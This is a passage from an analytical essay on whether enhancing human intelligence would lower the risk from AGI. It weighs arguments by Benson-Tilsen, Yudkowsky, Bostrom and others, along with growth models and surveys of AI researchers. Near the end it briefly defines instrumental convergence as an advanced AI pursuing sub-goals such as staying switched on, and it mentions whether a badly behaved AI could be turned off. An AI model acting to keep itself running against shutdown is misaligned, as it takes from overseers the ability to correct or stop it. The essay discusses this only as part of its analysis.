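Some of this work is clearly intellectual. An arms-control expert might have to find a way for inspectors to check what a rival's chips are doing without learning its commercial or military secrets. A good solution could make an agreement possible, but it wouldn't shorten the work of persuading legislators, which Benson-Tilsen himself later described as the slow part. The inspectors would also have to gain more than the researchers. In the earlier example of hidden training runs, inspectors were improving at half the researchers' rate. If enhancement doubled the researchers' pace, the inspectors would have to improve four times as fast to keep the gap from closing.

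Benson-Tilsen also tries to use the main objection, that many smart people would end up in capabilities research, to support his case. If they did, he argues, society would be directing talent to the wrong place, which is already a central source of risk. This problem is very hard to fix, so solving it may take more intelligence. He says more intelligence may also be needed for wisdom and good values, which depend partly on understanding, and for building social disapproval of AGI research that would last a century.

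The difficulty is that enhanced people would choose their first jobs before any of them had reformed the salaries and prestige that influence the choice. Benson-Tilsen also sometimes doubts whether people who raise the objection are sincere, since most of them aren't trying to find out why society would use greater ability for bad purposes. That doesn't affect whether they are right, though it may be a fair complaint about how they spend their time.

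### Whether abundance would weaken the motive

Supporters of AGI promise new technology, cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap goods. Benson-Tilsen replies that people could provide these themselves. If millions of geniuses were already working on cancer and ageing, fewer people would want to gamble on AGI, and anyone who wanted it for other reasons would lose the best public argument for it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that rapid progress by humans would leave much less justification for rushing. A participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong thread about an interview with Yudkowsky, describes an alternative vision to AGI in which society makes many human geniuses instead of a "supergenius non-social alien" and gets most of the hoped-for benefits much more safely.

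Benson-Tilsen thinks abundance might also change who wants to build AGI. He suspects that some gifted children turn to AGI after being bored at school, bullied or left without friends of similar ability, because it is an ambitious project they can pursue without anyone's permission. He has no idea whether this describes 4% or 40% of the people involved. If there were many more such children, they would have one another for company, and might prefer doing science together to building a machine that does it. A richer society could also afford more monitoring of AI research, and its governments would have more capacity to negotiate treaties.

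He cites the trend over several centuries towards longer lives, less war and more generous welfare as evidence that abundance makes societies behave better. But the wealth that paid for welfare also paid for computers and AI research. The trend may show that richer societies are kinder without showing that they are more careful with AI.

The main objection came in *New cause area*, the 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Benson-Tilsen had written that enhancement would show that nobody needs to risk everything on AGI. A commenter replied that AGI developers aren't worried about a shortage of high-IQ people over the next few decades. The commenter said that developers are trying to build AGI "because they think they can", and that they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it will be cheaper than people, easier to control, less in need of sleep, better at solving problems than the smartest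 possible human, and available much sooner.

Benson-Tilsen said he wasn't confident about their motives in either direction, but he noted that a single company asked to stop can answer that another company will do the research anyway. A strong global ban would remove that excuse, and people would then object that AI might cure cancer. He wants to be able to tell them that society can have the cure on a reasonable timescale without the danger.

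Another participant thought society would probably still pursue AGI if it could get there before the enhanced people did. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was quite uncertain about this and encouraged someone to study why developers want AGI and what would make capabilities researchers quit.

His answer supports part of the argument, since abundance could make a ban easier to accept. But abundance would do little to slow a race before there was a ban. Laboratory A hurries because it wants to beat laboratory B, and that doesn't change if a university discovers a cure for cancer. A richer society would also have more money to spend on chips. Even in a debate about a ban, people who are ill now may not be willing to wait for cures from scientists who haven't been born.

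### Would making people less intelligent reduce the risk?

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument starts from the claim that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AGI. He also finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest one, so he concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk. He calls this argument a proof but admits that it isn't one.

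It applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed in *The Reversal Test* as a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. In one of their examples, researchers surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others, and asked them to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and only 5.8% preferred the other group's service.

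Anyone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence has to explain why the present level is best. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, only a few points are peaks, where a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one.

The reversal test only shifts the burden of proof, and sometimes a good explanation meets it. Bostrom and Ord accept, for example, that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

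A sceptic can answer that, in the case of AGI, making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. Chimpanzees will never build AGI, and a slightly less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to do it. Muehlhauser, who suspected that the world would be safer if science advanced more slowly, could say this without contradicting himself. Bostrom and Ord ask about all the consequences together, and hardly anyone wants people to be less intelligent overall. But Benson-Tilsen asks only about the risk from AGI, and someone can believe that lower intelligence would delay AGI while also being terrible for humanity.

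The risk might rise with intelligence until people can build AGI, then fall once they are smart enough to reliably see the danger. Humanity would then be on the rising part of the curve, so a small increase in intelligence would raise the risk, and only a large one could take people past the peak. The reversal test can't rule this out, because it doesn't show which side of the peak humanity is on.

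A sceptic can agree that lower intelligence would be dangerous and still oppose raising it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the reason that institutions have adapted to the present level. Less able officials would manage existing technology badly, while much abler researchers would develop new technology faster than existing officials could manage it. A fast change in either direction could therefore do harm, even if higher intelligence would be safer once institutions had caught up.

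Bostrom and Ord discuss this kind of objection as "transition costs". Their example is the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than American units, but switching might not be worth the trouble. They think it is easy to exaggerate this problem for intelligence, because the transition happens once and the benefits are permanent. Schools often rewrite their curricula anyway, and smart children already grow up with less smart parents. This is convincing for curricula but not for AGI, because if regulation failed for ten years during the transition and somebody built AGI in that time, there might be no later benefits.

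Bostrom and Ord offer a second version of the test that accounts for transition costs. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent genetic treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd, even though the rise would bring the same transition costs as deliberate enhancement. They conclude that enhancement would have been good even without the poison. But people have plenty of reasons unrelated to AGI not to poison the water, so the example is little evidence about whether the rise would make AGI more dangerous.

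Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. At the twentieth century's pace of about 3 points a decade, average IQ would take between 100 and 170 years to rise that far.

Enhancement could increase the number of people with very high IQs much faster than it raises the average. If 10% of people gained 40 points, the average would rise by only 4, about as much as it once rose in 13 years. But in a country of 100 million adults, the number with IQs above 145 would go from about 135,000 to about 3.8 million. No institution has had to adapt to an increase like that. The reversal test is therefore a reasonable challenge to people who oppose small gains for any reason other than AGI, but a weak argument for the large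 gains that Benson-Tilsen hopes for.

### Solving alignment is a different aim

Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement mainly because they think it could help solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen also supports it, but he lists deference to Yudkowsky among his reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent opinions would be.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not distinguish a feeling of great insight from knowing how to turn lead into gold. A mistake about a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, whereas an alchemist's mistake did limited damage. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising,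 and might stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares take Einstein as a sign that this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before the clocks on satellites could have shown him the effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhancing human intelligence to asking an AI to solve alignment, because an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They consider humans "pre-aligned", since even the smartest share everyone else's basic motives. They accept that enhanced people might still try to seize power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives. Benson-Tilsen's argument about majorities requires open access to enhancement rather than a chosen team, so the two arguments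 can't simply be combined.

Several participants in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* doubted the plan. One suggested that if the problem is overconfidence, an organisation could correct it without enhancing anyone, by requiring certainty before the first attempt. Another thought alignment was probably about as hard as other technical fields and mainly lacked time and money. A third asked how someone with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. The reply was that nobody would have to control it if people that intelligent could design it to want the right things.

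Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes depend more on difficult ideas than bad outcomes do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but operating requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People who just want to build an AGI can keep trying and learn from each failure, while people who want a safe one may get only one attempt. They therefore have to rely on theory, which makes intelligence more important to them.

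In the second part of his essay, he uses the same lack of feedback to argue that alignment would gain less from extra brainpower. The two claims are compatible if a few extremely intelligent researchers could do without experiments but many moderately gifted ones could not. He worked on alignment for about a decade and has become pessimistic about it. In *New cause area*, he says he doesn't know whether enhanced children would help more by solving alignment or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

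This part of the case assumes a slowdown rather than showing that smarter people would cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against the rest of the industry, so the race would have to stop first.

Partial success in alignment research could even restart the race. Suppose A and B are both holding back because they put the risk of hurrying at 30%, and alignment researchers then reduce it to 5%. On the payoffs used above, each laboratory would do better to hurry whatever the other did. The research would make hurrying safer but raise the risk the laboratories run from zero to 5%.

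## The case that proportion matters more than speed

An earlier AGI might do no harm if everything else came earlier too, although both cases so far treat it as bad news. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, so history turns out the same but sooner. If it doubled the speed, engineers would build AGI in half the time, but alignment researchers would also finish in half the time, diplomats would negotiate twice as fast, and people would age twice as fast.

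An earlier AGI is worse only if something people need beforehand doesn't speed up as much. On this view, anyone judging enhancement should ask how much it would help alignment research and institutions compared with capabilities research. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect on the danger from long-range missiles depends on whether it comes before or after many countries have them.

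Scientists often call such steering futile, arguing that somebody else will do any research they refuse. Bostrom notes that they almost never say this when a government offers them more money, although the same logic would make the extra money pointless. He suggests that even a fairly altruistic scientist may take the grant, expecting the harm to come anyway. If everyone reasons like this, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

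### Lasting dangers and single steps

Enhancement would speed up research, but not everything. Children would still take two decades to grow up, and asteroids would arrive at their usual rate. Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks to judge whether this uneven acceleration is good or bad.

A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so the chance of disaster grows with the time spent in it. A soldier with his head above the parapet faces a state risk from snipers, and humanity faces one from nuclear war. If the risk is r per year, the chance of disaster within t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. At 0.2% a year, this is 9.5% over 50 years and 4.9% over 25. Enhancement that halved the time needed to leave the dangerous condition would nearly halve the risk.

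A step risk comes with a single transition, such as crossing a minefield. Running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, but a better map would reduce it. Enhancement would lower a step risk only if people were better prepared when they took the step.

Bostrom thinks of AGI mainly as a step risk, at least if the final leap to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is fast. He considers present state risks low, so a decade's delay would add little risk and could allow much better preparation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates both effects. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add up to a state risk of about 0.003% a year. The paper assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research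 lowers this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. The one-point figure is a guess, but delay would still reduce the total risk even if the true figure were 100 times smaller.

On the same numbers, speed matters little by itself. If enhancement brought AGI in 10 years rather than 20, humanity would avoid ten years of state risk, or about 0.03 percentage points. Losing 11 days' worth of alignment research would cancel that benefit.

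Waiting may be more dangerous than this, because other inventions could also cause a catastrophe. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies combine to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. Bostrom argues that superintelligence should ideally come before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not the reverse. But smarter people would presumably speed up work on both, which wouldn't obviously change the order. If Ord's 8% were spread evenly over the century, it would add only about 0.08 percentage points of risk a year, much less than the assumed benefit of another year of alignment research.

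Another reason to worry about waiting is that the Great Filter, whatever has kept the galaxy free of visible civilisations, may be a danger humanity has yet to face. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the next part of Bostrom's chapter, Kenzi Amodei raises this as a challenge to his belief that state risks are low. How much weight to give it is hard to know, since the filter may equally lie in the past.

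### Less time but more ability

With enhancement, people would have less time to prepare for AGI but would use it better. Bostrom thinks the net effect depends on what the preparation involves. Suppose scientists will one day invent a weapon that gives every later war a one in ten chance of ending humanity. The best preparation would be to learn to avoid war, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting one another. If extra intelligence hardly sped up this learning, enhancement would just bring the weapon sooner and leave less time to prepare.

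He thinks alignment is different, because nobody can get direct experience of a superintelligence until it is too late. Success therefore depends on how far the theory has advanced by then, and on how well people can apply it and improvise whatever is missing. Enhancement would clearly make people better at this, and it needn't leave the theory less advanced. If AGI arrives early only because people think faster, they will have done the same amount of thinking beforehand.

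Bostrom then gives two reasons why the theory might be more advanced. Alignment may depend more on exceptional ability than building AI does, and more capable people are more likely to see that alignment is important. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable as far as this risk is concerned. Muehlhauser, who leaned the other way, doubted that alignment was hard enough to require exceptionally able people. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why alignment might gain less than capabilities research.

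Bostrom's argument also has a gap, because AGI resembles both the weapon in his example and the theoretical problem he contrasts with it. Persuasion and diplomacy are slow, as Benson-Tilsen argues, so enhancement could help the theorists while leaving the diplomats too little time. Bostrom says that a later superintelligence would probably be safer, partly because violence has declined over the long term and international cooperation has grown. If those trends depend on generations growing up in peace, smarter researchers can't hurry them much.

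The research needed for enhancement could also change the proportions. Bostrom warns that work on one technology often delivers another. His main example is whole brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software. Scientists attempting this might learn enough about neurons to build a brain-inspired AI first, which he considers more dangerous than emulation. Developing powerful brain implants might have a similar side effect, since it would also require working out how the brain stores and processes ideas. Embryo selection relies on statistics about genes and test scores, so it would probably teach AI developers much less.

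### The dispute over economic growth

The best-known argument about overall speed comes from Yudkowsky's June 2013 post about economic growth, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He asked whether friendly AI was more likely to come before unfriendly AI in a world whose economy grew by 1% a year or by 4%. He leaned towards the slower-growing world, although he had grown up regarding economic growth as one of the best things that could happen to people.

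He thought developers could build unfriendly AI by combining many separate pieces and using plenty of computing power, so more people working at once would speed it up. Friendly AI would need a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers couldn't work on them all at once. Economic growth pays for more researchers of both kinds, but if he was right, it helps the builders of unfriendly AI more.

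Suppose friendly AI needs 15 successive insights that take two years each, while unfriendly AI needs 2,000 years of labour that any number of researchers can share. With 100 researchers on each project, unfriendly AI takes 20 years and friendly AI takes 30. Doubling both teams cuts unfriendly AI to 10 years and leaves friendly AI at 30.

Yudkowsky also considered the reply that a richer world would develop enhancement sooner. He answered that such a world would also develop unfriendly AI sooner, which could mean less alignment research before enhancement arrived and less time to use it afterwards. He was asking whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid opportunities to help the economy grow. He was not proposing to sabotage it, which he thought would be risky and make little difference.

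Katja Grace replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should have the opposite effect. If the population stays the same, growth means that each person gets more done. A researcher who no longer has to drive to work or do as many chores can make more progress in one career, before a successor has to learn the subject from the beginning. One person can then do in sequence work that would have needed several people in parallel, which she compared to "slowing down time".

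If everyone in the numerical example worked twice as fast, instead of having twice as many colleagues, unfriendly AI would take 10 years and friendly AI would take 15, because each insight would take only one year. This is much better for friendly AI than doubling the number of researchers, although it would still be built second.

Enhancement would make individual researchers faster, as Grace describes, and increase the number of people capable of doing research, as Yudkowsky feared. A small gain for everyone would mostly increase the number of capable people. Raising the average IQ by 5 points nearly triples the number of people above 145, but it makes each of them only slightly better at finding the next insight. A gain of 40 points for a few people who already work on alignment would mostly make those people faster. This is another reason to think that small, widespread gains are riskier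 than large ones.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post questioned the premise that alignment is harder to divide up. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians share work that seems naturally sequential. Another thought computer chip research had as much money as it could use, while alignment was so poorly funded that a richer world could help alignment more.

Paul Christiano, who later led an alignment team at OpenAI, thought the effect was far too small to matter. He listed five claims the argument needed, including that AGI would come quite soon and that a theory of stable goals was the main thing missing. He gave each claim at most even odds, and all five together less than 1%. He estimated that a 1% rise in productivity would make the future 0.00002% worse through this effect, while the benefit from a lower risk of war would be several orders of magnitude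 larger.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, even an event that has already happened. He combined some of Christiano's steps and gave much higher odds for the rest, for an overall probability of about 50% to 66%. He also said he was asking about the direction of the effect, not its size. Christiano's point about size is convincing for a 1% change in productivity, but less so for enhancement of 30 to 50 IQ points, which might speed up research much more.

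Christiano (2013), in *The value of prosperity*, estimates what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. The main benefit is that whatever people are paying for happens sooner. Ageing and natural disasters continue at their old pace, and he expects wars and accidents to speed up by less than deliberate work does. The rise is good overall if people mostly pay for good things and the harmful by-products are small enough.

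In 2014 he argued that general progress has little effect on the very long term. If the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, people in the 19th century would have lived better, but the same events would have followed 100 years sooner. Progress helps people solve problems, but it also makes most of those problems arrive sooner. He thought the balance between kinds of progress mattered about ten times as much as the total. He also ranked better decision-making, and probably greater intelligence, above other improvements in productivity. This ranking favours enhancing intelligence, as long as people use some of the extra intelligence to decide which work to do first.

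Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell later modeled the question in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, new technology can raise both consumption and the annual risk of catastrophe, and society can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short term, because it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology and leads people to pay for safety sooner.

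This result is strongest for state risks, like the one that fell from 9.5% to 4.9% when the time was halved. It doesn't apply to dangers that come from inventing something. Ten inventions that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe carry a total risk of 9.6%, however quickly people make them. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also accept that faster growth can increase the risk if governments choose bad policies, and a race in which laboratories skip precautions is a policy failure of this kind. In *Existential risk and economic growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version, one reader noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first 100 years. If AGI arrives within that time, the later fall in risk may come too late.

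### An illustration with a treaty

The earlier example of a treaty that comes too late can be extended to show when proportion matters and when speed does. In this version, which uses invented numbers, capabilities researchers need 20 years to reach AGI, and alignment researchers need 30 years to make it safe. Diplomats need 12 years to negotiate a treaty, no matter how intelligent anyone is.

| Effect of enhancement | AGI arrives | Alignment solved | Alignment work done when AGI arrives | Treaty |
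|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 30 years | 67% | 8 years early |
| Doubles both | 10 years | 15 years | 67% | 2 years late |
| Doubles alignment, adds 20% to capabilities | 16.7 years | 15 years | All | 4.7 years early |
| Doubles capabilities, adds 20% to alignment | 10 years | 25 years | 40% | 2 years late |

Doubling both makes the treaty late, as before, but alignment is still two thirds finished when AGI arrives.

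More generally, suppose enhancement makes capabilities research c times as fast and alignment research a times as fast. AGI then arrives after 20 ÷ c years, and alignment is solved after 30 ÷ a years. Alignment is solved first if a is more than 1.5 times c, so that outcome depends only on the proportion between them. The treaty arrives before AGI only if c is less than about 1.67, however fast alignment research goes. In this example, Bostrom's view therefore holds for alignment but not for the treaty.

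Whether smarter people could finish the treaty before AGI depends on why it takes 12 years. If half of that time goes on difficult technical questions, such as how to inspect a rival's chips, diplomats and engineers who think twice as fast could finish in nine years, one year before AGI. If nearly all of it goes on elections, ratification and building trust, they would still be late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar problem with AI that speeds up research. Governments might have to decide very quickly who may control a superintelligence and what rights digital beings should have, questions that institutions usually take a long time to settle.

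The treaty might still be necessary even if alignment were solved first. Nielsen argues that a perfectly obedient AI could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult, because the basic danger is the power it gives its user. He adds that making people more intelligent might help against an AI that disobeys, but could also create new opportunities for misuse.

People who worry about speed and people who worry about proportion recommend different policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises proposals that put more emphasis on proportion, including moving talent and computing power from AI research into applications, and speeding up work on safety, on society's resilience and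 on ways to verify what rivals are doing. In the example, delaying AGI by slightly more than ten years would let alignment finish first even if no one became smarter, and would leave plenty of time for the treaty.

### How much of the work is on safety

Far more researchers work on AI capabilities than on safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy. In 2023, Aschenbrenner had suggested that the world had about 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers. The two estimates use different definitions, and many of the 100,000 weren't trying to build AGI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, counted publications and found that safety made up about 2% of AI research between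 2017 and 2022, under a fairly broad definition.

The safety field is so small that even a slight preference for it among enhanced people would change the proportion of safety to capabilities researchers. Suppose there are 1,100 people in safety and 100,000 in capabilities, and 1,000 enhanced researchers join them. If they choose as people do now, about 11 will go into safety. If 10% choose safety, that field grows by 100 people, or about 9%, while capabilities grows by 900, or 0.9%. In this example, enhanced researchers would improve the proportion if more than about 1.1% of them chose safety.

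But the other 900 would still bring AGI closer. Foundational Research Institute's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* raises the question of whether outcomes depend on the fraction or the absolute number of people on each side. The absolute amount of capabilities research matters for the treaty because it sets the deadline. A few extraordinary researchers might matter more for alignment than either the fraction or the number, if Benson-Tilsen is right that the problem needs them.

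Money and computing power are harder to compare, since companies rarely publish how much goes to safety. OpenAI was unusually specific in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research. In May 2024 the company disbanded the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. This is only one case, but it shows how hard it can be for a company to reserve a fixed share for safety when it wants the same chips for its products.

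### What faster research has changed so far

AI tools now do a large amount of research work, so laboratories have already had to decide how to use the extra capacity. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

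METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It also reports that the AI capabilities relevant to research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". That makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how much AI tools have already sped up research.

If capabilities research in the illustration became twice as fast, alignment research would have to become more than three times as fast to finish first. Even a company that presents itself as especially concerned with safety might let capabilities research speed up more than alignment research, because it competes on the strength of its models.

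Other parts of research may limit the gain from faster programming. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, examined how much Anthropic's research speeds up when its programming does. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One commenter on his post reasoned, as in Amdahl's law, that if programming takes half of everyone's time, even instant programming could at most double total output. Another said that AI lets their team test product ideas more quickly, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

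Smarter people might ease this limit, because they could have better ideas as well as test them faster. Today's AI tools may help most with well-specified tasks, which would benefit capabilities research more than the conceptual parts of alignment. Enhanced people might instead help alignment more, if Bostrom is right that it depends more on exceptional ability. AI tools are also easy to copy, so a company can run thousands of them at once. This is more like adding researchers, as in Yudkowsky's argument, than lengthening working lives, as in Grace's.

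A company can also direct nearly all of its AI tools at building its next model, whereas enhanced people could refuse the job, resign, or become inspectors or legislators. Better AI can help build its successor within months, while a more intelligent child still takes two decades to grow up. Experience with AI tools is therefore a better guide to how competing companies use extra capacity than to what careers enhanced people would choose.

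## Whether intelligence brings recognition of the danger

If smarter people more easily see where AGI leads, as Benson-Tilsen argues, the smartest people alive today should already be unusually worried about it. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought their behaviour suggested otherwise. By the commenter's estimate, about 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. Ten years ago, such people might never have thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, depends surprisingly little on intelligence. Enhancing intelligence would then do little to improve humanity's poor strategic judgement, and could create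 more and harder problems that require good judgement.

Other participants disputed the figure of 11 million, but the argument works with a much smaller one. The 135,000 people with IQs above 145 in a country of 100 million adults are more than 100 times McAleese's estimate of 1,100 AI safety workers worldwide.

However, few people at any level of intelligence work on AI safety. If only a tenth of those 1,100 people scored above 145, such people would still be about 74 times as common in the field as in the general population. The much larger capabilities field presumably attracts very intelligent people too. So the comment shows that intelligence alone rarely leads people to work on the danger. It doesn't show whether intelligence helps them notice it, because a mathematician can worry about AGI and go on doing mathematics.

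The question most likely to change the commenter's mind about enhancement was how common strategic competence would be afterwards. In a provisional answer, Benson-Tilsen groups strategic competence with other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding people with very different views. He thinks each requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People with those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ. Those without them can partly compensate with intelligence and hard work, but only at a "fairly poor rate", and only if they have learned the right ideas.

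Suppose a good strategist needs an IQ above 145 and another trait, which one person in 100 has. The table shows how many good strategists a country of 100 million adults would have. The last column assumes that people with an IQ above 160 don't need the trait. Percentages are shares of the people with an IQ above 145.

| Enhancement | People above 145 | Good strategists if the trait is essential | Good strategists if an IQ of 160 can replace it |
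|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135,000 | 1,350 (1%) | 4,500 (3%) |
| Everyone gains 5 points | 383,000 | 3,830 (1%) | 16,000 (4%) |
| One person in ten gains 40 points | 3.8 million | 38,000 (1%) | 940,000 (25%) |

If the trait is essential, enhancement produces many more good strategists but increases the number of other people who could work on AI by the same factor. If a very high IQ can replace the trait, large gains greatly change the ratio of good strategists to those other people, and small gains barely change it. Benson-Tilsen's "fairly poor rate" suggests that the truth lies between the last two columns. He infers that it would also be valuable to influence the other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children among people who think well together.

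### What experts and other able groups believe

A direct test would require measuring people's intelligence and asking them about AGI. The main surveys of AI researchers didn't measure intelligence, but they do show what highly educated people who know the technology believe.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete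 by AI?* (2025).

The difference between a 5% and a 16% risk of disaster could decide whether laboratories race. On the payoffs used earlier for laboratories A and B, a director who puts the risk of hurrying below about 7% should hurry even if the rival is certain to take care. A director who puts it at 16.2% should take care if there is at least a 40% chance that the rival will too. Enhancement could therefore make restraint possible by moving the typical estimate from the median to the mean, even if researchers still thought disaster unlikely.

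Some researchers distrust these estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, agrees in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that answers depend on framing, and says it therefore keeps several versions of the questions.

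For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. They asked what one thing worried each researcher most, instead of asking for probabilities. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, and another 4% alignment and control. This doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

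In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But people who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Someone clever enough to foresee AGI might therefore become more worried about it, more eager to build it, or both.

More educated or expert groups are generally more optimistic about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These questions cover far more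 than extinction, and many of the experts make their living from AI.

Harvard undergraduates are another academically selected group, and most of them don't have careers in AI to protect. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain et al., 2024), about 40% of 273 students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. This gap is the opposite of what one would expect if academic ability by itself made people worry about AGI, though its size may mean little because the surveys differ in date and setting. Harvard students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree than those who hadn't, but worried students may also be more likely to take such a class.

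Only one of these studies compared answers with a measure of ability, and it tested language models rather than people. Kauk asked 241 models the extinction question, using price as a rough measure of capability. A typical model's estimate of the risk rose from 7% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive, but letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. The answers probably reflect what people have written about AI, including published surveys, so they are very weak evidence about how smarter humans would think.

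### People who have not looked

Many able people have heard that AI might be dangerous but haven't studied the reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an advanced AI would pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal was.

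Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). The difference was larger for familiarity with scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew that subject well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

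Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence is limited. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. Some of the experts were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, who had presumably studied the arguments because they were already concerned. That would produce a correlation even if the arguments persuaded nobody.

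Field also ran an experiment that could distinguish between these possibilities. Participants read one of four short texts, three of which warned about technology, and rated their beliefs before and afterwards. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

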